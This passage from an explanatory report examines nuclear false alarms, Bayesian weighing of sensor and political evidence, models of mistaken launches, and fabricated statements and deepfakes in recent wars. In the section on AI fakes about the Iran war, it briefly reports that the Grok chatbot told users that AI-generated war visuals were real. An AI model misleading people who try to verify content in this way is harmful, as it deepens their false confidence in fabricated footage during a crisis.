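Independent sensors work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to trigger false alerts from all of them. For example, sunlight reflected off clouds can trigger a false alert from a satellite but not from a radar. If the same cause can trigger both sensors, the second alert adds no evidence, even if two alerts look convincing.

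Two sensors that agree are much weaker evidence of an attack if their false alarms are even slightly dependent. Suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that would also set off the second. The chance that an alarm from both sensors is false then rises from about one in 1,000 to about one in eleven.

The shared cause can be outside the sensors, like the faulty chip of June 1980, which was in the equipment that passed warnings on. It could also be software. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes Pentagon plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Agahi thinks such systems could help operators notice a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings. That would reduce false alarms, but if one program interprets both feeds, an error in it can corrupt both. Agahi also separates detecting a launch from deciding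 whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context. Much of that context enters the formula through the prior.

When a sensor detects nothing, this lowers the odds of an attack only if the sensor would have detected a real one by then. In the first minutes of the 1983 alarm, the Soviet radars would not yet have detected a real attack.

### When tension counts as a sensor

The American warning system once used something close to this calculation. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, as saying that NORAD gave roughly equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, which was the general estimate of how likely an attack was at the time. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, political tension and a false alarm from the satellites or radars could therefore be enough.

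There is some logic in this, because in the invented example, moving from the calm prior to the crisis prior multiplies the odds of attack by about 1,000, nearly the same as an alert from an independent sensor. The chance of attack is around 50 per cent whether two sensors give an alert on a calm day or one does on a crisis day.

But 50 per cent is too low to be called "high confidence". Tension is also an unusual kind of evidence, because nobody has a record of its false alarms. Engineers can count how often a satellite has reported launches that did not happen, but not how often people in a capital have wrongly felt that war was near. That feeling may also come partly from earlier false reports.

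The prior is a judgement, and small differences in it matter. Suppose one adviser thinks the chance of an attack today was one in 1,000 before the alert, and another thinks it was one in 100,000. Both accept the sensor's error rates and use Bayes' rule correctly. After the same alert, the first puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent and the second at 1 per cent. Any evidence available in the next fifteen minutes is unlikely to show whose prior was right. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls such figures "fuzzy" because they rest on so little evidence, and asks how much weight a prudent decision-maker should give to that uncertainty.

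Analysts have to judge the signs of an attack before any leader does. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who has seen some of these signs and must either alert the decision-maker or wait to learn more. The choice depends on the signals, whether they are independent or correlated, and how the analyst thinks the crisis is developing. Waiting may provide data from a second sensor, but it leaves everyone above the analyst less time to respond.

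### How sure a leader would need to be

The decision to fire depends on the harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on the probability of an attack. Let C be the harm from launching on a false alarm, and B the extra harm from holding fire if the attack is real. Firing makes sense only if the probability of an attack is above C / (B + C). If a war started by mistake would be 99 times as bad as a delayed reply to a real attack, a leader should be more than 99 per cent sure before firing.

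One alert in a crisis falls far short of that standard, but two independent alerts meet it. The threshold depends on what a country would lose by waiting. The United States has submarines at sea that could retaliate later, so its B is probably small compared with C. A government that expects a first strike to destroy most of its weapons may see a much larger B and accept weaker evidence.

### Modelling a mistaken launch

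Bayes' rule deals with one alert at a time. To estimate how often a false alert might lead to a launch, Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use for nuclear power plants. The mistaken launch is at the top, and the combinations of events that could cause it are below. The model multiplies by the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough.

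Three kinds of event can start the process:

- a false alarm serious enough for a Threat Assessment Conference;
- during a crisis, a lesser alarm that nobody has explained by the time the window closes;
- a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country.

In each case, a mistaken launch then requires officials to raise the alarm to the level of a Missile Attack Conference and the leader to decide to launch. The model treats false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. If *x* is the yearly rate of mistaken launches calculated from the model, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*).

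In the model, the length of the decision window affects the chance that a false alarm is still unexplained when the window closes. If crews take *y* minutes on average to explain a false alarm and the window lasts *w* minutes, that chance is e^(−*w*/*y*). The middle value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. With the one-sensor windows that the model uses for a crisis, about 0.3 per cent of false alarms suggesting an intercontinental attack on the United States would still be unexplained when the window closes, and about 1 per cent for Russia. For an apparent submarine attack, the share is about 40 per cent for the United States and practically 100 per cent for Russia.

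At the American alarm rates of 1977 to 1983, each country would have between two and fifteen first-level alarms during a three-week crisis. In the model, alarms that look like a submarine attack are often still unresolved when the time to judge them runs out.

The formula assumes that long alarms are very rare. If alarms last 3.5 minutes on average, only about one in 5,000 would last half an hour, as the alarm of 3 June 1980 did. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the formula may underestimate how often alarms last that long. Barrett and colleagues list this assumption among those that need checking against data.

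### Are the inputs guesses?

Most of the model's inputs are ranges, and it draws values from them 10,000 times to produce a spread of results. Some ranges are based on records, such as the counts of American alarms, but others are based on very little evidence. For example, the range for the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis is zero to 6 per cent. The most likely value is 2 per cent, which amounts to counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only such crisis in fifty years.

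The model's weakest input is the probability that a leader launches after receiving a false alarm. For calm periods, the modellers found one relevant case, the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, in which Russia did not launch. From that single case, their method gives an average launch probability of one in three. They found no cases for crises, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two.

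This is a serious objection to the headline estimate of 2 per cent a year, because the launch probability multiplies everything beneath it in the tree. If leaders in a crisis would fire on only one such alarm in a hundred, the crisis part of the estimate is about fifty times too high. The modellers also think their figures for crises and nuclear terrorism are probably too high. But they leave out many ways the system could fail, and they assume that terrorists do not time an attack to coincide with a crisis.

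They respond by putting less weight on the particular numbers than on the ranges and trends. The mean is 2 per cent but the median is 0.9 per cent, because a few draws with very high risk pull the average up. They also ran a version in which leaders never believe a warning of an attack out of the blue. The mean fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.001 to 5 per cent. In that version, the risk is roughly proportional to the chance of a crisis, so halving the number of crises would roughly halve the risk. In the main version, halving the number of crises would remove only about a quarter of the mean risk, since half of the total comes from calm periods.

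Bad inputs affect the model's comparisons less than its totals. An error in the launch probability raises or lowers the estimated risk from all crisis alarms together, so it does not change which of them is more dangerous. When the modellers tested the uncertainties, the important ones included the length of the decision window, the number of serious alarms a year, the chance that leaders would launch, and whether an alarm indicated a submarine-launched missile or an intercontinental one. The likelihood of nuclear terrorism mattered little, although it is very uncertain.

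Outside checks on the model are weak. By 2012 there had been 37 years without a mistaken launch under the modelled procedures, but that record rules out only average risks above about 8 per cent a year. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studied the failure of deterrence, had estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman.

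### Volunteers in the president's chair

Experiments with people should help estimate the chance that a leader would launch, which is very uncertain. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual-reality simulation to learn which retaliatory options people consider valid, and what information and advice affect their choice. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card of codes that an American president uses to authorise a launch. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from September to December 2021, recruiting Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

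In ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, Guardian reporter Julian Borger describes trying a simulation in which the participant wears a headset and plays the president. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. It said with high confidence that they were heading for the American mainland, most likely for the missile silos in the north-west, and gave an estimated toll of two million Americans. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide with the launch plans had been trained to say nothing.

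IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes a game in which the player has 15 minutes and a choice of retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Fifteen minutes is also the best guess for how long an American president who waits for both sensors would have.

Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations. According to the Program on Science and Global Security, they concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any US president would meet "the basic expectations of rational decision making" during an incoming strike. They also deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, set for release in December 2025, so that other researchers could check their interpretation of the sessions (Weiner and Kütt, 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*).

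Students and officials in a headset know that nobody will die, and few of them have a president's experience or staff. A real president would be under greater stress, which could impair their reasoning or make them more reluctant to kill millions. The study gives reason to question the official picture of calm calculation, but it is weaker evidence of what any particular leader would do.

The briefing also doesn't explain what "high confidence" is based on, which a real president would need to know. It could mean that two independent sensors agree or, under the rule Blair described, that one sensor has raised an alarm while relations are bad. In the invented example, the chance of a real attack is 99.9 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. A president who hears only the phrase cannot tell which case applies and would have to use part of the fifteen minutes to ask.

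### Numbing and overload

Slovic and Lin argue that leaders could make a terrible choice even with accurate information. One reason is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of people who suffer. Another is that leaders focused on an immediate aim, such as saving troops or stopping an attack, can give too little weight to larger consequences that are harder to picture, such as famine after a nuclear war.

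Their main evidence is a survey experiment in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), in which 2,957 American adults read a mock news story about a ground war with Iran. In the story, the United States was expected to win, but a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner and, in most versions, prevent any further American military deaths. The projected number of those deaths varied from 100 to 40,000 between groups, and one version did not mention them. Half of the groups read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half read that it would kill 2 million.

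The twentyfold difference in deaths hardly affected support for the strike. Slovic and Lin report that 31.6 per cent preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 people, and 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone saw both strikes side by side, along with the option of continuing the ground war. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

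Support followed a similar pattern when soldiers' lives were at stake. A strike that cut expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero attracted more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 soldiers.

These respondents were judging a first strike in a war their country was winning, under no time pressure and with no doubt about the facts. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would believe a false alert. It is relevant to the next decision, whether to order the use of force, and suggests that the options presented affect that choice. If the comparison effect also applies to presidents, a list of strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people could make a strike that kills 5 million look restrained.

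The argument about AI goes beyond what the survey tested. Slovic and Lin point out that warnings, images, reports and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them, and that some will be false, some ambiguous and some true. In a hypothetical exercise they describe, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as a possible sign of preparation for an attack. But a country that fears attack might also move its launchers to protect them. If the movement is about as likely whether the country is preparing to attack or protecting its launchers, the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to one, and the report should barely change the odds of an attack.

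A large number of reports can make an event seem better confirmed than it is. If ten different programs each summarize a launcher's movement from the same satellite pass, the summaries contain only one observation, but an official with fifteen minutes and a full inbox may count them as ten observations.

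## Fabricated statements and war footage

Fabricated statements and videos could push a government towards force in three ways. Its leaders might believe a fake. Its citizens might believe one and demand a response the leaders would rather avoid. Or fakes might become so common that leaders dismiss a real message, such as an enemy's ceasefire order, as fake.

Much of the writing about these dangers is hypothetical. *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, for example, works through three invented scenarios. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), they may seem implausible, but recent history shows otherwise. Journalists and fact-checkers have now traced enough fakes to check some of this writing against real cases.

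### An invented quotation from an Iranian general

By August 2026 the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran, with pauses, for more than five months. President Trump had just announced a halt to all attacks to give peace talks a chance. Three days later, on the morning of 5 August, an anonymous X account in India posted a quotation attributed to Brigadier General Ahmad Vahidi, commander of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In the post, as quoted in *How A Fake Iran Nuclear Claim Travelled From India To Netanyahu* (Dwivedi, 2026), Vahidi supposedly said that as long as the United States and Israel had nuclear weapons, "we will continue working on them for our national security".

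Iran has denied for decades that it wants a bomb, so this would have been a historic admission. There is no evidence that Vahidi made it. Business Standard's *How false nuclear claim about Iran ricocheted from India to Washington* (2026), a New York Times investigation that the Indian paper republished, traces how the quotation spread. A longer Chinese version of the investigation, 凤凰网's *伊朗在研制核弹”？* (2026), adds the size of the accounts. The times before the speech come from ynet's *Did Iran’s IRGC chief really vow to develop nuclear weapons?* (2026), which the Israeli news site published that night.

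| When | Who passed it on | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | An anonymous Indian account with 175,000 followers | The quotation, with a photo of Vahidi |
| Two hours later | A second Indian account with 82,000 followers | A Hindi translation |
| About 3½ hours before the speech | Mossad Commentary, an unofficial Israeli account | A warning that Iran was playing for time and there would be no deal |
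| About 3 hours before the speech | The English-language account of Israel's Channel 14 | The claim that Iran had admitted this for the first time |
| Evening | Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, speaking in Jerusalem | A head of government's word that Vahidi had said it |
| After the speech | The US ambassador to the UN, a US senator and Fox News | The conclusion that Iran had been lying |

Nobody who repeated the quotation seems to have looked for the original. Mossad Commentary, which has no known link to Israel's intelligence agency, belongs to an entrepreneur named Gedaliah Blum. He told the Times that he thought the words came from a radio interview, but he could not remember where he had found them. He had posted them because he believed that Iran was determined to get a bomb, regardless of what Vahidi had said. Channel 14 is a private station that supports Netanyahu, and its English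 account usually republishes translations of its Hebrew reports. But the Hebrew service had not reported this quotation, according to ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu, Fox News*.

Netanyahu's son Yair replied to the Israeli posts within minutes. Less than three hours later, Netanyahu told a state ceremony that Vahidi had that day "explicitly" declared that Iran intended to continue developing nuclear weapons. He added that Israel would do everything necessary for its security, with or without an agreement. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, shared Channel 14's post with the comment "Finally admitting what has been obvious for years". Senator Rick Scott cited it as the reason Trump had been right to act against Iran. On Fox News, a presenter read it out to a retired general who had commanded American forces in the Middle East.

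The claim then returned to India, where outlets credited it to the "Israeli media". The round trip took about fifteen and a half hours, according to ynet's *הציטוט הדרמטי שלא נאמר, וגלגולו של פייק* (2026). Darren Linvill, who tracks propaganda at Clemson University, called this a classic case of narrative laundering, in which someone plants a lie and passes it through enough sources to make it look true. A viewer in Washington who had heard the quotation from a broadcaster, a prime minister and an ambassador still had only one piece of evidence, an anonymous post with spelling mistakes. An overloaded official can likewise mistake ten summaries of one satellite pass for ten pieces of evidence.

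AI contributed almost nothing to the hoax, which anyone could have carried out in 2010. The quotation was plain text, and the cartoonish AI-generated mushroom cloud that accompanied it in the first post was decoration.

Checking it did not require special tools either. ynet noted within hours that no Iranian outlet had carried the statement, and a Wall Street Journal reporter asked on X whether it had appeared anywhere else. Waltz's post later disappeared without explanation. Fox News told viewers that the quotation was "unverified and inaccurate" and said it regretted the error, but only after the Times had made inquiries (Stephen, *From India to Israel to US*). Scott's post was still online in mid-August.

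### Did Netanyahu believe it?

The Vahidi quotation is the clearest recent case of a fake reaching a leader who can order a strike, though it is less clear that it deceived Netanyahu. His office never explained how the words got into the speech. It told ynet that it stood by his statement that Iran's rulers seek nuclear weapons, which is a different claim from the one he had made about Vahidi. Some weeks earlier, Netanyahu had said in an interview that Iran already had atomic bombs. If he believed that, the quotation could hardly have changed his estimate of what Iran was doing, but it was useful in an argument with an ally who was negotiating. He may have been fooled, or he may not have cared much whether the words were real.

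Better checking could prevent a fake from raising the risk of war by misleading a leader. It would help less with a leader who is looking for a reason to act, because another reason would probably turn up. Linvill thought someone had written the quotation to wreck the peace talks, and some Israeli officials suspected an illegal influence campaign aimed at both Israelis and Americans. Iran's foreign ministry blamed Israel without offering evidence. Nobody has established who invented the quotation.

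The quotation reached people who could order the use of force and became part of the public argument for it, but no published account connects the quotation to a military order.

The natural comparison is the 2016 exchange between Pakistan and Israel, in which the fake was also text. Pakistan's defence minister seems to have believed the false report of an Israeli nuclear threat, and he answered with a veiled threat of his own. In that sense the deception was more complete than the one in 2026, although the two countries were not fighting at the time.

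The fake threat was also much easier to undo. A threat only works if the country making it wants to be taken seriously, so this one ended once Israel disowned it. A fake confession is harder to undo. Iran would deny having a weapons programme whether or not it had one, so Israeli leaders could learn very little from its denial of the Vahidi quotation. The same problem arises with a fake launch order. If this reasoning is right, the most worrying fakes are those that appear to reveal a secret, and they need not involve a convincing face or voice.

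### Fake presidents on hacked channels

During the war in Ukraine, two fakes that used a president's likeness had a large audience from the start because hackers put them on real broadcasters' channels.

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky appeared on the website of the television station Ukraine 24, and its message ran in the station's news ticker. In the video, the Ukrainian president seemed to call on his troops to lay down their arms immediately (Uttryck Magazine, 2025). The forgery was poor, with a head that did not quite match the body. Ukrainian officials had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect a fake surrender, and Zelensky responded with his own video the same day. Social media companies removed the clip, but copies kept circulating. There is no record of any Ukrainian unit surrendering because of it.

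The fake Putin address of 5 June 2023 may have had more effect. Radio and television stations in Russian regions near the border broadcast a speech in which the president seemed to announce a Ukrainian invasion, declare martial law and tell residents to evacuate. The Kremlin said the same day that hackers were responsible and that Putin had given no such speech. According to Uttryck Magazine, some Russians followed the evacuation orders. If so, it was a rare deepfake with a visible physical effect, but the evidence is weak. Shelling had already driven thousands of people out of the border town of Shebekino in the days before, so it would be hard to tell who left because of the broadcast.

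Both fakes were easier to counter than the Vahidi quotation. Zelensky and Putin could appear in public within hours, and the people who were supposed to obey them had good reason to believe the correction. Soldiers also normally get their orders through their commanders, so a video that contradicts those orders is more likely to make them call their commanders than surrender. The fakes might have done more harm if military communications had failed at the same time.

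A forged president could still be dangerous despite these two cases, because both fakes were plainly meant for the president's own side. A Russian commander who saw the real Putin announce an invasion would also get orders, while a Ukrainian commander would have only the broadcast and whatever his intelligence services could add. Neither government is known to have treated its enemy's fake as real, but the fakes tested this only by accident.

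### Fakes that reach the public

A leader can know that a video is fake and still face a public that believes it. Suppose a clip shows enemy soldiers shooting prisoners. The army establishes by morning that the shooting never happened, but opposition politicians have already demanded revenge, and a government denial looks like an excuse for doing nothing. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they back down. Fabricated footage of atrocities could increase that damage even if nobody in office believes it.

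The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best case for studying fabricated statements and war footage, because both countries have nuclear weapons and both governments were under intense public pressure. An AI-altered clip showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. Other false reports did not involve AI, such as the claim by Indian television channels that the Indian navy had attacked the port of Karachi.

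These stories spread widely, but it is hard to find a decision that they changed. They may even have made the conflict easier to end. The lost jets and the burning port were both imaginary Indian victories. A public that thinks it is winning may demand more fighting, but it may also let its government stop, and both governments accepted a ceasefire after four days while telling their citizens that they had won. Nobody has shown that false victories made this easier, but it is at least as plausible as the more common fear that they made the conflict worse. The content of a fake probably matters more here than the number of people who saw it, because an invented massacre would not give a government the same chance to stop.

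### How much of the footage was AI?

The Iran war of 2026 brought far more fakes. In April, a report by the news agency AFP, carried by Al-Monitor (2026), said that the agency's fact-checkers had published more than 500 debunks since the war began, a rate they had never seen in such a crisis. Between a fifth and a quarter of the false items used AI, which means at least 100 AI fakes. The rest, at least three-quarters of the total, used older methods such as miscaptioned footage.

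The count is useful, but it leaves out any fake that was too convincing to detect, because fact-checkers choose popular items that they can disprove. It also measures how many false items circulated but not how many people believed them.

Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* describes AI videos of a tearful American soldier in a bombed embassy, captured American troops kneeling beside Iranian flags, and a destroyed US fleet. Many came from paying accounts with blue check marks. X lets such accounts earn money from the attention they attract, so someone with no stake in the war could still profit from a fake. X announced a crackdown on AI war content, but the fakes kept coming. Its chatbot Grok also told users who asked that a number of AI visuals were real, which could leave people who tried to check a video more confident in it.

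States were also involved. In March, the Clemson researchers identified about 60 accounts linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The people running them had posed as Latina women from Texas or residents of the British Isles and built followings by posting about immigration or Scottish independence. After the first strikes on Iran on 28 February, they switched to supporting the Iranian government.

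A video on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, seemed to show an attack on an Israeli nuclear power plant, and most users who commented appeared to believe it. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project, reported that the video was AI-generated and that Israel has no operational nuclear power plant. Other posts with the same claim named the research centre in the Negev desert that experts widely associate with Israel's nuclear weapons. A real strike there would have been a grave escalation. But the people who believed the claim were in China and had no influence over Israeli decisions, and Israel's government could check for itself whether its reactor had been bombed.

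Most war footage shows events that the government involved can check for itself. A government usually knows better than anyone whether an enemy has hit its bases, sunk its ships or captured its soldiers. Fakes about events on its own territory can mislead its citizens, but they are unlikely to mislead its general staff. Fakes about an enemy's statements or intentions are harder to rule out, because a government cannot observe those directly.

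EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, describes a false claim from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran that Iranian officials and state media repeated for weeks. State television withdrew it on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". This is the one clear case of officials holding on to a falsehood for a long time, but it does not show the public pushing them, because the officials were supplying the public with the story themselves. It does suggest how awkward a retraction becomes once officials have committed themselves, which is the part of the argument about audience costs that matters most in a crisis.

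### False pledges from neutral countries

Several newer fakes attribute false statements to Indian leaders, and these could in principle be more dangerous than fake explosions. India had stayed out of the Iran war, but in early March 2026 a doctored video seemed to show its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, supporting the attack on Iran. The Week (2026) reports that the government's fact-checkers published the original, in which he was talking about something else, and blamed a Pakistani disinformation campaign. A week later someone added AI-generated audio to real footage of India's army chief at a conference in Delhi to link India to a strike in the war. Organiser's *PIB debunks viral clip falsely linking India to Israel strike* (2026) reports that he had actually said India was monitoring events and staying neutral.

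In August a third fake added a mutual-defence pledge to Narendra Modi's Independence Day address. The pledge treated an attack on "any one of the three" partners as an attack on all of them. DigitEYE India compared the fake with a full recording of the speech and found no such pledge. Modi had spoken about the economy and infrastructure.

Anyone who believed these clips would have had to change their view of which countries were on which side of the war. An Iranian commander who thought that India had joined his enemies might treat Indian ships in the Gulf as hostile. A false defence pledge could embolden one country and alarm another. But these clips are among the easiest fakes to expose, because the speeches were public and the originals were online. Foreign ministries employ people to read such speeches in full, and no government is known to have responded to any of the three clips. A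 forged pledge from a private meeting would be harder to expose, because there would be no public recording to compare it with.

### The living prime minister

The opposite problem occurred in March 2026, when Netanyahu was alive but many people would not accept video of him as evidence.

The rumour of Netanyahu's death began on 11 March, when someone posted a video, probably AI-generated, of a man who looked like him lying on a heap of rubble. The next day Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the start of the war. Users circulated a screenshot in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers, a well-known mistake of older image generators, and concluded that he was dead and the briefing was AI-generated. PolitiFact went through the footage and found five fingers on each hand throughout. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted that a post in which Vladimir Putin seemed to confirm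 the death came from an account called @MrputinSpoof.

Netanyahu then posted a second video, in which he asked someone whether they wanted to count his fingers. Viewers objected that his cup was still full after a large sip. He appeared in a third video with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and some users said his ears were the wrong shape, according to the AFP report in Al-Monitor.

More video was never likely to settle the matter, because someone who thinks Israel can fake one video will think it can fake three. The sceptics needed a different kind of evidence. Huckabee's presence helped, because the US government could ask its ambassador whom he had met. Governments with embassies in Israel could therefore check easily. Iran had no ambassador there to ask, although it had an intelligence service.

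The doubt appeared in a statement by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who vowed on their official website to pursue and kill Netanyahu "if this child-killing criminal is alive", according to NE Herald's *If he’s alive, we’ll kill him*. The Guards, Iran's main military force, may not have known whether he was alive. More likely the wording was a taunt, since they had no reason to end a rumour that suited Iran. Either way, the doubt did not restrain them, because the threat applied as long as he might be alive.

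Others dismissed real evidence from Iran. An X account claimed that the New York Times had published an AI-generated picture of huge crowds in Tehran after a new supreme leader was named. PolitiFact reported that the picture was authentic and had been taken by a photojournalist. Someone in Washington who believed the claim would have underestimated how many supporters the new leader could bring onto the streets.

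Israel's government had itself made official video harder to judge. Netanyahu's account posted a 72-second message in Farsi, a language he does not speak, urging Iranians to take to the streets and "finish the job" of overthrowing their rulers. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the picture was real and the voice was AI, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. The video was a deepfake by the usual definition, but it was also a real message from the Israeli government. An analyst who dismissed it because a detector flagged it would have missed an authentic call for an uprising.

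### What doubt does to a real message

Bayes' rule shows how a large supply of fakes makes true statements less convincing. To use invented numbers, suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has ordered its forces to stand down. Then a broadcast appears in which the enemy's president announces the order. If the order is real, such a broadcast would appear 90 per cent of the time. If there is no such order, the chance that someone would fake the broadcast is 1 per cent when fakes are rare and 30 per cent when they are common.

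| | Fakes rare | Fakes common |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a broadcast if the order is real | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a broadcast if it is not | 1% | 30% |
| The broadcast multiplies the odds by | 90 | 3 |
| Chance that the order is real, after the broadcast | about 91% | 25% |

The broadcast is the same in both columns, and the leader reasons correctly in both. Where fakes are common, the leader still thinks the enemy has probably not stood down, and keeps the missiles ready. The same reasoning offers some protection against fake threats, because a sensible leader discounts those too. Disbelief is therefore dangerous mainly when a real message would have calmed things down, which could be true of most of the important messages in the middle of a war.

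No government is known to have used force because it mistook a real message for a fake. The nearest case is an attempted coup in Gabon. In January 2019, a group of soldiers tried to seize power a week after President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, appeared in a New Year video that some of his opponents called a deepfake. The government put down the attempt within hours. Later examinations of the video found no good evidence of forgery. The soldiers said the speech had strengthened doubts about whether Bongo was fit to govern, which a real video of a sick man could have done. The case shows that doubts about a leader's appearance can contribute to a decision to use force, but the deepfake rumour's role is unclear.

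### Dumbacher's argument

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), published in Foreign Affairs in December 2025, is the best-known case for treating fabricated statements and war footage as a nuclear danger. Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the potential for nuclear accidents is still as high as it was during the Cold War, and that American warning systems are not ready for AI. According to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, her central worry is that automated early warning and convincing fake video, images and audio could together produce a fatal mistake at a critical moment.

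A deepfake combined with a warning-system alert is more worrying than a deepfake alone. The video can change how likely an attack seems before the alert arrives, although it cannot make a satellite detect a rocket. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a single alert on a crisis day raised the chance of attack from one in 1,000 to about 50 per cent. Suppose that shortly before the alert the leader watched a fake speech in which the enemy's president promised to strike, and wrongly judged that such a speech was ten times as likely if an attack was coming as if it was not. The same alert would then raise the leader's estimate to about 91 per cent.

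In this example, the video raises the leader's estimate of the chance of attack only to about 1 per cent before the alert. But a false alarm then leaves the leader close to certain of an attack, when without the video the odds would have seemed about even. The error would be hard to notice afterwards, because everyone in the room would remember the alert but few would remember how the video had affected their reading of it. A procedure that counts political tension as a sign of attack, as Bruce Blair said NORAD's once did, would be especially prone to this error.

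#### Governments can ask each other

Critics can reply that leaders do not rely on social media, since they have intelligence services, embassies and, in some cases, hotlines to their adversaries. The Ukrainian fakes support this reply because armies with working chains of command ignored them.

The Vahidi episode supports it less well. Washington and Tehran were in contact over reopening the Strait of Hormuz at the time, yet Waltz, an American ambassador, still passed on the quotation as an admission. However, a mistaken post on X has minor consequences, and Waltz was not deciding whether to order a strike. People may check more carefully when the stakes are higher. The episode shows only that officials who have a channel may not use it before they speak, particularly if they already believe the false claim.

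Governments can also lie through private channels. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to allege that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Western governments feared that Russia was creating a pretext for escalation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarises an article by Polina Sinovets, who argues that the campaign, which she says included deepfakes, risked a war between NATO and Russia. The United States, Britain and France jointly rejected the allegation, and international inspectors visited the Ukrainian sites and found no sign of such work. The channels did help in the end, but partly because there was time for an inspection that took days.

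AI may weaken private channels more directly by making it easy to impersonate the person at the other end. In September 2024 someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister held a live video call with Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee. The caller looked and sounded like the former minister, but Cardin became suspicious and ended the call after being asked whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. A head of state's secure line would be much harder to get onto than a senator's video call, but officials in a fast-moving crisis often use whatever channel is available.

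#### Cheap lies work as well

The record strongly supports this objection. Plain text led to the nuclear reminder in 2016 and the passage in Netanyahu's speech in 2026, while the deepfakes of two presidents had little effect. At least three-quarters of the false items that AFP debunked in the Iran war did not involve AI. Even an effective ban on deepfakes would not have prevented most of the cases with any link to a leader.

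But this is an objection to blaming AI, and Dumbacher's nuclear worry still stands. A leader whose estimate rises because of a forged sentence is in the same danger as one who has watched a forged speech. The objection does change the remedy. A tool that detects AI-generated images would have flagged the mushroom cloud in the first Vahidi post but not the quotation beside it. A junior official would have stopped the deception by asking where the general had said it.

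AI can still do two things that forged text cannot. It can impersonate a known person live, as in the Cardin call, and it can lead people to doubt real recordings. Written statements were always easy to forge, so leaders have long used their faces and voices to show that a message is theirs. Netanyahu tried this three times in March 2026 and failed to convince the people who doubted him.

#### No deepfake has caused a strike

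Nobody has documented a military strike that resulted from a deepfake, although AFP alone counted at least 100 AI fakes early in the Iran war. If each had been a real opportunity to cause a strike, the 1/(*n* + 2) rule would put the average estimate of the next fake's chance of causing one at about 1 per cent or lower, and the rule tends to overstate rare dangers.

Few of these fakes had a fair chance of causing escalation. Most showed battle scenes to people who could not order military action. Israel and the United States were already exchanging strikes with Iran, so a fake could at most have changed the target or timing of a strike, which an outsider would struggle to detect. Iran also has no nuclear weapons. The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan comes closest to Dumbacher's scenario, but its best-known AI fake was a false admission that two jets had been lost. As far as anyone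 knows, nobody has released a forged launch order during a missile exchange between two nuclear powers.

Governments also have good reasons to keep quiet about being fooled. The public knows about the false intelligence report on the Chinese ship because four people talked to CNN. If a fake video had briefly put a bomber squadron on higher alert, the officers involved would probably have classified the incident, and it would be missing from every count of deepfakes that did no harm.

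## Spoofed positions, forged imagery and tampered sensor data

Governments can check a suspicious claim against measurements. If a video shows a hostile warship entering their waters, they can look up the ship's position, order a satellite picture or ask a radar crew. Spoofing undermines these checks by feeding a receiver or sensor false data that it processes as real. One person with a computer can easily add a nonexistent ship to a public map. Making a missile-warning satellite report a launch that didn't happen is far harder, and there is no public record of anyone doing it on purpose.

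| Feed | What the receiver can check | What it cannot check | What would expose a fake | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Whether the signals agree with one another | Who sent them, for most civilian signals | Landmarks, ship's radar, motion sensors | A small group locally, a state across a region |
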